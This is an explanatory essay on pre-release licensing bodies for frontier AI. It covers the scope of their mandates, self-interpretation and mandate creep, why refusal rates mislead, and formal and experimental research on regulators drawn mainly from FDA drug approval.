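# Licensing bodies for AI before deployment: how far their mandate reaches, who interprets it, and how often they refuse

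## What a licensing body for AI is, and how to read its refusals

A licensing body for AI is a public authority that decides whether a developer may release an AI system. It can allow the release, refuse it, or allow it on conditions. Lawyers call the underlying rule ex-ante approval. The activity is prohibited until an authority allows it, and the applicant has to provide the evidence for allowing it. Most products don't need approval in advance. A company can start selling ladders without it, and if the ladders break, the courts deal with it afterwards.

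AI licensing is young, so its proponents usually point to older bodies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving the most capable AI models, borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a certificate for a new design. The maker and the agency work out a set of tests on prototypes (loads, extreme conditions, flights), and the agency checks the results against federal rules. If the design passes, the maker may build and sell that model of plane. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar process for medicines, but the main tests are clinical trials on thousands of patients, after which a review team has six to ten months to decide.

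The AI version in *Certified Safe* would begin earlier, with training. A developer would need permission before training a model with more computing power than some large threshold. (A threshold is a measurable line, in computing power, revenue or test scores, above which a system falls under the rules.) During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Such proposals nearly always aim at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

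### Licensing and three arrangements that resemble it

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, give vaccines as an example of licensing in the strict sense. The maker sends the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label. It cannot sell the vaccine while the agency reviews the file and perhaps inspects the factory.

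Under conformity assessment, a certifier checks the product. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the European Union goes to a notified body, usually a private firm, which a national authority has designated. The company chooses and pays the notified body, which issues the certificate. The state writes the rules and supervises the certifiers.

Under filing, or notification, a company only has to give the government information. American arms manufacturers, for example, must register with the State Department, but registration does not entitle them to export anything, which requires a separate licence. However, Guha and colleagues point out that pesticide "registration" in the United States is effectively a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency fully weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it.

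Voluntary pre-release testing formally leaves companies free to decline, as under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Eight weeks after the order, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. If companies cannot in practice decline such a process, it amounts to de facto licensing.

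These arrangements differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. Under a true licence the applicant must wait for approval, while under filing it can proceed unless the authority objects. Some bodies that people call licensing bodies fall in between, because their power to refuse expires. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and a House bill of November 2026 would require a security review of powerful models but let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A body like that becomes a filing office if it has too few staff to meet its deadlines.

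### Where the proposal came from

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Andrew Tutt had already proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in a law review in 2017. Hendrix (2023) recorded the Senate exchanges in *Transcript*. Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities", and later asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where a commission has to license a plant before anyone can build it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred the FDA as a model. He wanted developers to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists to check it. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses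 of AI and thought existing regulators could enforce most of them.

When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, Altman said the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. BigDATAwire (2023) reported mixed reactions the next day. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* considered licensing insufficient on its own, and reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a position similar to Altman's. By May 2025 Altman was instead telling senators to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long", testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from 2023. Others have since taken up the proposal. An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams called for frontier developers to need a federal licence before they could float on the stock market.

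The main objection in 2023 was that licensing would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued this in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. If only a handful of licensed firms can build the best models, those firms gain market power and political influence, and thousands of applications share the same security vulnerabilities. They also thought licensing would be unenforceable because malicious developers would ignore it, and falling costs would keep adding to their number. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019.

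I don't think these two complaints sit comfortably together.

A licence that anyone can evade protects the firms that hold one only if honest small companies bear the cost of licensing and few customers would buy from the evaders anyway. That is possible but needs evidence. Guha and colleagues add evidence from medicine, where the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to market was $1.141 billion. That figure covers research as well as approval, so it indicates the barrier to entry in one licensed industry but not how much of that barrier comes from licensing.

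Altman proposed setting the licensing threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest measure and capability the more accurate one. In Guha and colleagues' view, the problem is that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. A threshold based on computing power therefore misses models that matter, while one based on capability covers more developers every year.

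### The choices that make up such a body

Whoever sets up a licensing body has to decide who appoints its members. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked who else might run it, he offered to send recommendations. The two dangers are industry influence and politicised vetting, in which approvals depend on the applicant's politics, speech or favour with those in office instead of the legal criteria. The Common Dreams piece argues for licensing but warns against letting any administration use the licence to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models.

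A licensing body's mandate is the set of products, actors and risks over which it has legal power. Lawmakers can license the company or the model, and they can require the licence before training or only before release. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have covered only platforms with many users and large sales. Such a threshold could miss a developer before its first major release; Guha and colleagues observe that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. A very broad mandate creates a different problem. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* cautions that a single AI regulator would overlap with the agencies that already oversee medicine, finance and transport.

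However carefully Congress writes the remit, cases will come up that its words don't settle. For example, developers update their models all the time, and someone has to decide when an update is large enough to need a new licence. If the body decides for itself, this is self-interpretation, which means deciding what the words that define its own mandate cover. Enough decisions that broaden its control produce mandate creep, which is growth in what a body controls without a matching decision by the legislature. Congress greatly enlarged the FDA's powers in 1938 and 1962, but neither enlargement counts as creep because Congress made both by statute.

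The criteria for a licence can be loose or tight. Marcus's test, which weighs benefits against harms, is loose, especially for general-purpose models. Engineers can design a crash test because they know what a crash looks like, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released. A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took to Congress in 2026 has tight criteria. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only where the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Tight criteria leave little room for favouritism, but they also prevent the body from acting on a danger that nobody thought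 to list.

Taxpayers can pay for the reviews, applicants can pay through fees, or developers can hire evaluators directly. Anthropic's draft has developers hire the evaluators, on condition that the payment does not depend on the result, but a developer that chooses its evaluator can still choose a different one next year.

An applicant who is refused a license usually goes to court afterward, where much depends on deference, the practice by which a court accepts an agency's reading of a law if the reading is reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop anything. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines two further complications in American law. First, the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs, and courts are hostile to prior restraint, a government bar on expression before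 publication. The paper concludes that this protection does not foreclose regulation. Second, due process would require the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that determines what a refusal takes away and so, presumably, what kind of hearing the developer can demand.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A licensing body's refusal rate (or rejection rate) is an obvious measure for judging it, but one that is easier to calculate than to interpret. The rate is the number of formal refusals divided by the number of decided applications in a period, or $R/(A+R)$ for $R$ refusals and $A$ approvals.

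A hypothetical licensing body receives 100 applications in a year. It approves 70, 25 of them with conditions the applicant didn't want, and refuses 5. Another 15 applicants withdraw after a discouraging meeting, and the body returns 10 files as incomplete. The refusal rate is 5 out of 75 decisions, or about 7%. With withdrawals and returns included, it is 30 out of 100. With conditional approvals added, 55 of the 100 applicants didn't get what they asked for. The withdrawals, returns and unwanted conditions are informal refusals, which are outcomes that stop or change an application without a recorded refusal. Delay is another. Some applicants withdraw because they have run out of money or changed their plans, so 30% is too high because it counts every withdrawal as a refusal, while 7% is too low because it counts none.

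The most famous refusal in the history of drug approval was informal. *Certified Safe* credits Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, with rejecting the application for thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause birth defects. She did so by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time, until the company withdrew it in 1962. A table of formal refusals would omit this case.

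Companies that never apply are harder still to count. Some drop a product because they expect a refusal, and others redesign it to stay under the threshold. Because companies act on these expectations, the refusal rate is a poor measure of strictness. It best measures the gap between what applicants expected and what they got. Suppose a body doubles its demands. Refusals jump in the first year because applicants are still working to the old standard. By the third year they know the new one, companies with no chance of approval don't apply, and the rate may fall back to where it started even though far fewer products reach the market. A strict but predictable body can therefore refuse almost nobody, just like a lax one.

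Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so a licensing body might decide a dozen applications a year. Even if each application had a 22% chance of refusal, independently of the others, the body would refuse none in about one year in twenty. One year's figures would therefore be very weak evidence of how the body behaves.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A licensing body can wrongly approve something it should have refused, or wrongly refuse something it should have approved. The public sees wrongful approvals far more easily. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The drug had needed no approval, but the case shows how visible a dangerous release can be. People could connect the deaths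 to a named product and company, and Congress passed a new drug law the following year. Wrongful refusals have victims too, but when a patient dies for want of a medicine that would have worked, her family has usually never heard of the medicine.

A licensing body eventually finds out about a bad approval, because evidence accumulates once the product is on sale. It may never find out about a bad refusal, because a refused product generates no such evidence. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to lean towards refusing or asking for one more study.

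It is less clear that AI will follow the pattern. A refused frontier developer is a rich company that can easily get press coverage, and a rival may release a similar model within months, giving everyone a rough idea of what the refused model would have done. When Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, the whole industry knew about it. But the customers who would have benefited from a model that was never released are still as invisible as the patient, and the press reports the developer's loss instead.

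Four questions remain. How should lawmakers set up a licensing body, from its appointments to its appeals? Can the body widen its own mandate by interpreting it, and who can stop it? How do its formal and informal refusals change over the years? Which designs limit mandate creep and politicised vetting without leaving the body unable to refuse? No AI licensing body has a long enough record to settle any of these questions, so most of the evidence has to come from bodies that have spent decades ruling on medicines, reactors, surveillance warrants and patents.

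## Formal models of approval decisions and of growing remits

To build a formal model, a researcher specifies the actors and what each wants, knows and may do, then works out how they would behave if they all pursued their aims consistently. Political scientists and economists have built several such models of approval bodies, mostly with the FDA in mind. Older research examines why government agencies grow.

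### A regulator that refuses by waiting

In the model of Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, a single regulator receives a steady stream of new drugs and reviews each one for as long as it likes. Every drug has a true level of danger, $\mu$, which the regulator cannot see. It sees only the harm that builds up in trials:

$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma z(t)$$

Here $X(t)$ is the harm observed by time $t$, $z(t)$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Longer trials average out more of the noise and give the regulator a better estimate of $\mu$.

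The regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. Approving a drug brings a political payoff, $A$, which is larger when many people have the disease and they lobby well. It also costs the regulator whatever harm the drug goes on to do. Recalling a bad drug doesn't repair the damage, because by then everyone has concluded that the agency blundered. Since the regulator cannot take an approval back, waiting for more information has a value of its own. So the regulator should not approve as soon as a drug's apparent danger drops below the payoff. It should hold out for something better:

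$$\text{approve when } \hat\mu(t) \le \delta A - \text{(value of learning more)}$$

The left side is the current estimate of danger. The discount rate $\delta$ converts a one-off payoff into a yearly figure, so it can be compared with a danger that does harm every year. The threshold is strict early in a review, because there is still a lot to learn, and relaxes towards $\delta A$ as evidence comes in.

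This regulator cannot refuse a drug, but some drugs never get approved because their estimated danger never falls to the approval threshold and the review never ends. Carpenter calls this de facto rejection and notes that the FDA of the time worked in much the same way. It declared an application "not approvable", and the company could always send more data. A body like this would report a refusal rate of zero, and its de facto rejections would be among its pending applications.

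If a drug's danger depends partly on the company that makes it, the regulator learns something about the company from each earlier product. In Carpenter's equations, the regulator is half as uncertain about a company with one approved product (and nothing pending) as about a newcomer, and a quarter as uncertain about a company with three. Less uncertainty gives the regulator less reason to wait, so familiar companies get quicker approvals, up to a point even when their safety record is worse than average.

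Companies that reach a market early also get shorter reviews. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop lobbying for new ones. If every drug for a disease cures 40% of those who take it, the first can cure 40 patients in 100, the second 24 of the remaining 60, and the third about 14 of the remaining 36. The payoff from approval shrinks with each drug, and the reviews get longer.

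Applied to AI, the familiarity result means that a leading developer would probably get its fifth model approved faster than a start-up would get its first, even with identical test results and no favouritism. The early-entry result applies less well because it fails when later products are much better than earlier ones, as they have been in AI. Carpenter also lets the payoff depend on a company's political clout. He had well-connected companies in mind, but a low value could equally represent an applicant the government dislikes, whose application would simply take longer.

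### Firms that choose whether to apply

In Carpenter's model, companies apply at the same rate however strict the regulator is. He acknowledges that in reality stricter agencies receive fewer applications, more slowly, but he doubts that only companies with good products would ever apply. If they did, the regulator would have no reason to review products carefully and would approve them all at once. Companies with bad products would notice and apply, so the regulator would have to start checking again. A strict, predictable body can therefore have a refusal rate near zero only if it keeps checking just as hard when it finds nothing wrong, and funding for that is difficult to defend.

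*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) builds the applicant's choice into the model. A company has a product of uncertain quality, which is either a promising type or a weak type. The company knows the type, but the regulator knows only how common each type is. The company can run up to two public trials, each of which succeeds or fails, and along the way it can apply for approval or give up. Both trials and applications cost money. The regulator approves an application if its expected quality is above the regulator's standard, $k$, and refuses it if it is below. If the two are equal, the regulator refuses some applications at random.

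For example, suppose a promising product starts with an expected quality of 3/10, a weak one starts with 2/10, and the regulator requires 0.32 for approval. A successful trial adds one to the top and bottom of the fraction, and a failed trial adds one to the bottom only. After one success, the promising product is at 4/11, or 0.36, and meets the standard. The weak one is at 3/11, or 0.27, and would need a second success.

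A company that applies after a single successful trial may have a promising product or a weak one. If the regulator approved all such applications, companies would submit every weak product that had a lucky first trial, and when promising products are rare, the average quality of these applications would fall below the standard. So the regulator refuses just enough of them that companies with weak products gain nothing by applying early. Suppose 30% of products are promising, a trial costs 0.003 and an application costs 0.15, in the same units as quality. Carpenter and Ting's formula then gives a refusal rate of 28% for these early applications.

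If the cost of applying rises to 0.20 and the standard stays the same, the refusal rate falls to 14%. The higher cost deters some weak applicants, so the regulator needs less threat of refusal to deter them. Wrongful approvals rise from about 35 to 41 per 100 early applications, because the mix of applicants ends up the same and the regulator approves more of them. These costs also allow another stable outcome, in which nobody applies before the second trial. An application fee can therefore halve a refusal rate without changing the regulator's standard.

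Company size also affects which errors are more common, because large companies run trials more cheaply. Carpenter and Ting expect that after short testing, wrongful approvals will be more common for large companies' products and wrongful refusals for small companies'. They expect the reverse after long testing, because a small company that has paid for years of trials has shown confidence in its product.

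They tested the predictions about wrongful approvals on two sets of FDA records. For the first set, of 196 drugs, they counted the lines of serious warnings the agency added to the label after approval. For the second set, of 1,071 drugs, they recorded, among other things, whether a rich country later withdrew the drug, which happened to 6.1%. The prediction for long testing held up in both sets. Support for the prediction for short testing was weak, and in the first set it was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

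Carpenter and Ting did not test their predictions about refusals. Most drugs approved in other countries eventually get approval in the United States, so there would be too few wrongly refused drugs to analyse, and a drug wrongly refused everywhere leaves no evidence of the error. In their records, about one in six drugs that had reached human testing (2,789 of 16,723) had gone on to an FDA application. Companies had dropped the rest or were still developing them.

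Companies may also apply with products they know to be bad. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a company applies whenever its expected profit is not negative. The regulator approves a product if its trial results would be sufficiently unlikely for a product that doesn't work, say a 5% chance or less. A useless product then has up to a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial costs $20 million, a 5% chance is worth $50 million, so the company should apply. To deter it, the regulator would have to lower the 5% threshold to below 2%. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator who ignores these incentives may be overrun with worthless applications, and proposes a contract that caps the applicant's reward according to the strength of the evidence.

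Designers of frontier AI licences should worry about bluffing, because approval may be worth billions and a test campaign probably costs a small fraction of that. *Certified Safe* suggests, more optimistically, that even a weak checkpoint that relies on a company's own records, with little verification, may lead the company to test more, because more testing could speed up approval. But unverified records are also the easiest to bluff with.

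### Firms that give up first

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model approval as persuasion. A company (the "informer") pays for research, and a regulator (the "evaluator") observes the results. Both start with the same belief about the chance that the product is good, and each new result raises or lowers it. The company gains from any approval, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. If a bad approval hurts the regulator four times as much as a good one helps, it breaks even on approval when it believes the product has an 80% chance of being good.

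Research continues until the belief reaches one of two lines. The regulator approves at the upper line, $S$. The company gives up at the lower line, $s$, where it judges success too unlikely to be worth the money. The regulator controls at most the upper line and the company always controls the lower one, so projects in this model fail only when the company gives up.

Henry and Ottaviani prove that when the regulator raises the upper line, the company raises the lower one. More work for the same prize makes it quit earlier. If the future counts as much as the present, the chance of approval from a starting belief $q_0$ is

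$$\frac{q_0 - s}{S - s}$$

Suppose 100 products each start with a 50% chance of being good. The regulator approves a product when that chance reaches 80%, and companies abandon it when the chance falls to 10%. About 57 products get approved, of which 11 are bad, and companies abandon about four good ones. If the regulator raises its threshold to 90% and companies respond by quitting at 20%, about 43 get approved, of which only four are bad, but companies abandon 11 good ones. The regulator refuses no products in either case. The quitting points are made up, but the direction of the change in them comes from the proof.

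How high the upper line sits depends on who can commit to what. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match to periods in the history of American drug regulation:

| Arrangement | Rough historical match | Approval line | When companies quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | After 1905, when doctors judged drugs on the makers' evidence | Lowest: the regulator's break-even point | Latest |
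| The regulator can always ask for more | After the 1938 Act | Highest | Earliest |
| The regulator fixes its standard in advance | After the 1962 amendments | In between | In between |

A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence will, because the company pays for it. Companies expect this and quit early, so the regulator loses information it wanted. If the regulator can commit to a lower standard beforehand, both sides do better. This is a good argument for publishing the tests for an AI licence before developers start on them. A new body with no settled tests would be in the 1938 position, even if its officials were entirely reasonable.

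Which arrangement is best for society depends on the cost of research. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, a regulator that fixed its standard in advance would make no errors. When research is expensive or delay matters, Henry and Ottaviani find that it is often better to leave the decision to request approval to the company, because the regulator ignores the company's costs and gains and so sets its standard too high. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models another way to keep companies from quitting, in which the regulator pays part of the cost of trials. After each trial, the regulator approves or asks for more. If the evidence is still insufficient when time runs out, the process ends with neither an approval nor a formal refusal.

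### Two years with 22 refusals

In all of these models except Carpenter's 2004 one, applicants respond to the body, so the refusal rate depends on who applies as well as on how strict the body is. For example, a body might receive 100 applications, 20 of them for unsafe products. If it refuses 90% of the unsafe products and 5% of the safe ones, it refuses 18 unsafe products and 4 safe ones, 22 in all.

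A few years later, companies have learned what the body requires, and only 5 of the 100 products are unsafe. Applying the same standard, the body refuses an average of 4.5 unsafe products and 4.75 safe ones. The refusal rate has fallen from 22% to 9.25%, and about half of the refusals are now wrong, because there are fewer unsafe products to catch and more safe ones to refuse by mistake.

| | Unsafe applications | Total refused | Safe products refused | Unsafe products approved |
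|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Later year, same standard | 5 | 9.25 | 4.75 | 0.5 |
| Later year, same number of refusals | 5 | 22 | 17.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose instead that the body still refuses 22. Only 4.5 of those can be unsafe products, so it must be refusing 17.5 of the 95 safe ones, or about 18%. That is more than three times the old error rate, and about four out of five refusals are now wrong. The published refusal rate would be 22% in both years, so readers would see no change.

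The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. A critic who sees refusals drop from 22% to 9.25% may accuse the body of lowering its standards when the applicants have improved. Telling these cases apart requires an independent estimate of the applications' quality, for example from a second team that reviews a random sample without knowing the first team's decisions.

If the share of promising products rises far enough, the regulator in Carpenter and Ting's model approves every application of the kind it used to refuse at random. So a body whose refusals stay level while its applicants improve is probably responding to something else. It might have an informal quota, or fear that it would look unnecessary if it never refused. Its staff might also unconsciously shift their idea of what counts as unsafe, as laboratory volunteers do when bad cases become rare. The second explanation concerns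 the organisation's survival, which is where theories of bureaucratic growth start.

### Budgets and turf

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) assumes that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget. The legislature knows what the agency's work is worth to it but not what the work costs. The agency knows both, has no competitors, and makes the legislature a single offer of a set amount of work for a set budget.

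In a simple example, a licensing agency's reviews cost $6 million each. The legislature values the first review at $9.95 million and each further one at $0.1 million less than the one before. It should want 40 reviews, because the 40th is worth slightly more than it costs and the 41st slightly less. The agency offers 80 reviews for $480 million. The legislature values 80 reviews at exactly that amount, so it is no worse off than with no reviews, and it accepts. Each review after the 40th costs more than it is worth, and these losses cancel the whole net benefit of the first 40. The agency ends up twice the size it should be.

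If Niskanen is right, a licensing body that interprets its own mandate will interpret it broadly, because each extra model it covers is another review it can charge for. This prediction depends heavily on the legislature being unable to find out what reviews cost. Critics objected that officials gain little from a budget they must spend entirely on work, and Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the money left after necessary costs. An agency that wants to increase this surplus may prefer fewer, overpriced reviews.

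Carpenter and Ting describe a 1992 American law under which drug companies pay a fee for each application ($573,500 by 2004), and the FDA used the money to hire examiners. A licensing body funded this way depends on applicants for income, so it has a reason to widen its remit and a reason not to deter applicants. This could keep its refusal rate low while its remit grows.

James Q. Wilson disagreed with Niskanen about what officials want. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that agency heads will often give up money to keep their autonomy, by which he meant an undisputed territory and the freedom to run it as they see fit. They fight off rivals who try to take over their work and look for tasks nobody else is doing, but they turn down tasks that would distract from their main mission, force them to share control or create enemies. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, was reluctant to have the FBI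 take on drug enforcement, which he thought would corrupt his agents.

On this view, a licensing body's remit grows in some areas and stays the same or shrinks in others. A body set up to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons might readily claim authority over models trained on genetic data but actively avoid ruling on political bias in chatbots. Carpenter's regulator would behave similarly because it also guards its reputation. He notes that observers attribute much of the discretion Congress gave the FDA in 1962 to the agency's handling of thalidomide. That gives an agency a reason to be seen refusing something dangerous.

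### Capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the agency that is supposed to regulate it. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few large companies each have a lot at stake in a regulation, while millions of consumers each have very little, so only the companies organise. They most want the state to protect them from new competitors, and a licence does that very well. Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), added that politicians also need voters, so the industry rarely gets everything it asks for.

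A licensing body captured by the industry it regulates could interpret its mandate broadly or narrowly. It would extend the mandate to newcomers, and perhaps to models that anyone can download, but find reasons to exempt the leading companies' own products. Sometimes the industry wants less regulation, and the remit shrinks. A study finding that most refused applicants were small companies would fit capture theory.

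Carpenter's regulator favours large and familiar companies without being captured by anyone, so an advantage for those companies does not prove capture. He wrote *Protection without Capture* largely to make this point against Stigler, who had advised economists to infer the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Carpenter suggests ways to distinguish familiarity from capture. When researchers compare companies with the same number of previous applications, the advantage of large companies should fade if it comes from familiarity but persist if it comes from capture. Carpenter also expects early entrants to gain most where patients are well organised, whereas under capture the organisation of producers would matter. A frontier AI licence with a handful of applicants would be unlikely to supply enough cases for either test, so accusations of capture will be hard to check.

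### What a legislature hands over

Delegation theory starts from the legislature. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran ask when Congress writes the details of a policy itself and when it leaves them to an agency. The agency knows more about how a policy will turn out but may have different goals from Congress, so Congress grants it discretion within limits.

In their model, some event that only the agency can observe shifts the result of any policy by an amount between $-R$ and $R$. The agency's favourite result lies a distance $a$ from that of Congress. If all shifts are equally likely, the best amount of leeway for Congress to grant is

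$$d = R - a$$

and none at all if $a$ is larger than $R$. Congress should delegate more when a subject is uncertain and less when it distrusts the agency. Epstein and O'Halloran checked this against more than 250 major postwar laws, and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency. AI is about as uncertain as policy subjects get, so the theory predicts a broad grant with vague words, especially if the same party controls Congress and the White House.

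The formula assumes that the agency stays within its limits, but an agency that interprets its own mandate can move them. Suppose that $R$ is 10 and $a$ is 7, and measure Congress's loss by the average squared distance between the result and the one it wanted. If Congress writes the rule itself, the loss is about 33. If it grants a leeway of 3 and the limit holds, the loss falls to about 26. If the agency can stretch the limit freely, it always gets the result it prefers and the loss is 49, so a Congress that expected this would refuse to delegate. With an agency whose preferences are closer to Congress's ($a = 4$), the loss is still about 33 if Congress writes the rule, but about 12 if it delegates and the limit holds, and 16 if the limit does not hold. Delegating is then worthwhile in either case. Letting a body interpret its own mandate therefore does the most harm when lawmakers distrust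 it, and officials who want broad powers have some reason to want a court that can hold them to their limits.

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) explains why Congress may not correct an agency that overreaches. A new law needs the House, the Senate and (usually) the president. Suppose a statute requires a licence for "highly capable" models without defining them. The House would like a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations of training compute, the Senate $10^{26}$ and the president $10^{27}$. The licensing body starts at $10^{27}$ and later lowers the threshold to $10^{25}$. The president objects, but the House has what it wanted and blocks any change. If the body went on to $10^{24}$, all three would prefer $10^{25}$ and could pass a law saying so. The body can therefore move the threshold up or down between $10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$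 without a vote in Congress.

### Where the theories disagree

Suppose a developer updates a licensed model and the law doesn't say whether the update needs a new licence. Niskanen's agency requires one, because updates are frequent and each adds another review. Wilson's agency hesitates, because it wants to keep a rival agency from claiming updates but worries about too much routine work and about being blamed when a popular product is delayed. A captured agency exempts updates by the big developers but requires a licence from a small company that has adapted somebody else's model. Under delegation theory, the answer depends on what the agency's leaders want, and their reading of the law stands as long as at least one of the House, the Senate and the president would rather keep it than accept any replacement.

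These explanations can't all be the main force at the same body at once, but many observations fit several of them. If the number of models under review doubles, Niskanen would point to the budget and Wilson to the lack of rivals. Delegation theorists might say that Congress left the wording vague so that the body could do this. Twice as many models may also have become dangerous. It would be more telling if a body turned down a wider remit that came with more funding, which would count against Niskanen, or widened its remit over the objections of every large company in the industry, which would be hard for Stigler to explain.

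A model can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, but not that the assumptions hold for a particular body or how large the effect is when they do. Carpenter proved that an uncaptured regulator would favour established companies, which refutes the claim that such favouritism must come from capture but leaves open whether the FDA was captured.

The approval models were also developed for drug regulation, where decisions are frequent. Carpenter counts more than 10,000 new drug applications to the FDA since 1950, so he can reasonably assume that the regulator and companies learn steadily about each other. If an AI licensing body received a dozen applications a year, and its tests changed as quickly as the AI models, both sides might still be unsure about each other when the rules changed again.

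The models also assume that people reason much better than they really do. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test of a related game, in which one participant played a researcher who could pick a flattering sample and another played an evaluator who decided whether to grant approval. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly, although their behaviour mostly changed in the predicted direction from one version of the game to another. A licensing body does the evaluator's job, so the models probably predict how AI developers will treat a licensing body better than they predict how its officials will decide.

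## Experiments on how gatekeepers' standards shift

Reviewers can start refusing things they used to approve without anyone deciding to tighten the standard. Psychologists have produced this drift in the laboratory by changing the mix of cases people judge. Economists have studied the records of approval offices, where similar applications sometimes go to different reviewers more or less by chance, or where a rule changes how long a reviewer can spend on each one.

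### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of what people do when examples of a category become rare. In the first, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half came from the blue end. After 200 dots, the researchers cut that share in steps for some of the students, until it reached 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing an even mix judged the same colours the same way at the end as at the start.

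The researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. They found it again with 48 students who judged 800 computer-generated faces as threatening or not. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see neutral faces as threatening.

The last study most closely resembles the work of a licensing body. Levari and colleagues wrote several hundred short proposals for experiments on people and paid 361 Americans to rate whether each should go ahead, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"). They classed proposals averaging 4 or less as unethical, those above 6 as ethical and those in between as ambiguous. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reactions when it caused itching.

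Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board, and each approved or rejected 240 proposals. At first a third of the proposals were unethical. For about half the students, that share began to fall after 96 proposals and was about 4% for the last 72. By the end, these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start, while the other students were not.

The paper's abstract calls the newly rejected requests "innocuous", which is a little strong, since the change was in the ambiguous group. But the outside raters had, on average, leaned towards allowing even those, so the students were moving away from the raters' view with no new information about any proposal.

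Levari and colleagues report effect sizes as regression coefficients, which measure how much more the answers changed over the session in one group than in the other, adjusted for each item's position on its scale. The coefficient was 12.5 for the first dot study (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1), 4.8 for the faces (3.1 to 6.5) and 5.1 for the proposals (3.1 to 7.1). All three are above zero, but none can be read as a percentage of extra refusals. The results also don't imply that students rejected as many proposals at the end as at the beginning, so a shift like this might explain only part of a refusal rate that stays level while applications improve.

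### Warnings, money and feedback

Levari and colleagues tried several ways to stop the shift. They told one group that blue dots would become less common and asked another to judge each colour the same way throughout, but the shift still appeared in both. A third group got the second group's instruction and a chance at a $10 bonus for the most consistent participants. The coefficient in that group was 15.3, against 22.0 for people who had no instruction, so the money seems to have reduced the effect but left most of it.

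Feedback works much better, but it may overcorrect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged dots online, once without feedback and once being told after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, they widened their idea of blue when blue dots became rare, as in the original study. With feedback, they narrowed it and failed to recognise some of the bluest dots. In a pilot version, the shift was about twice as large with feedback as without it.

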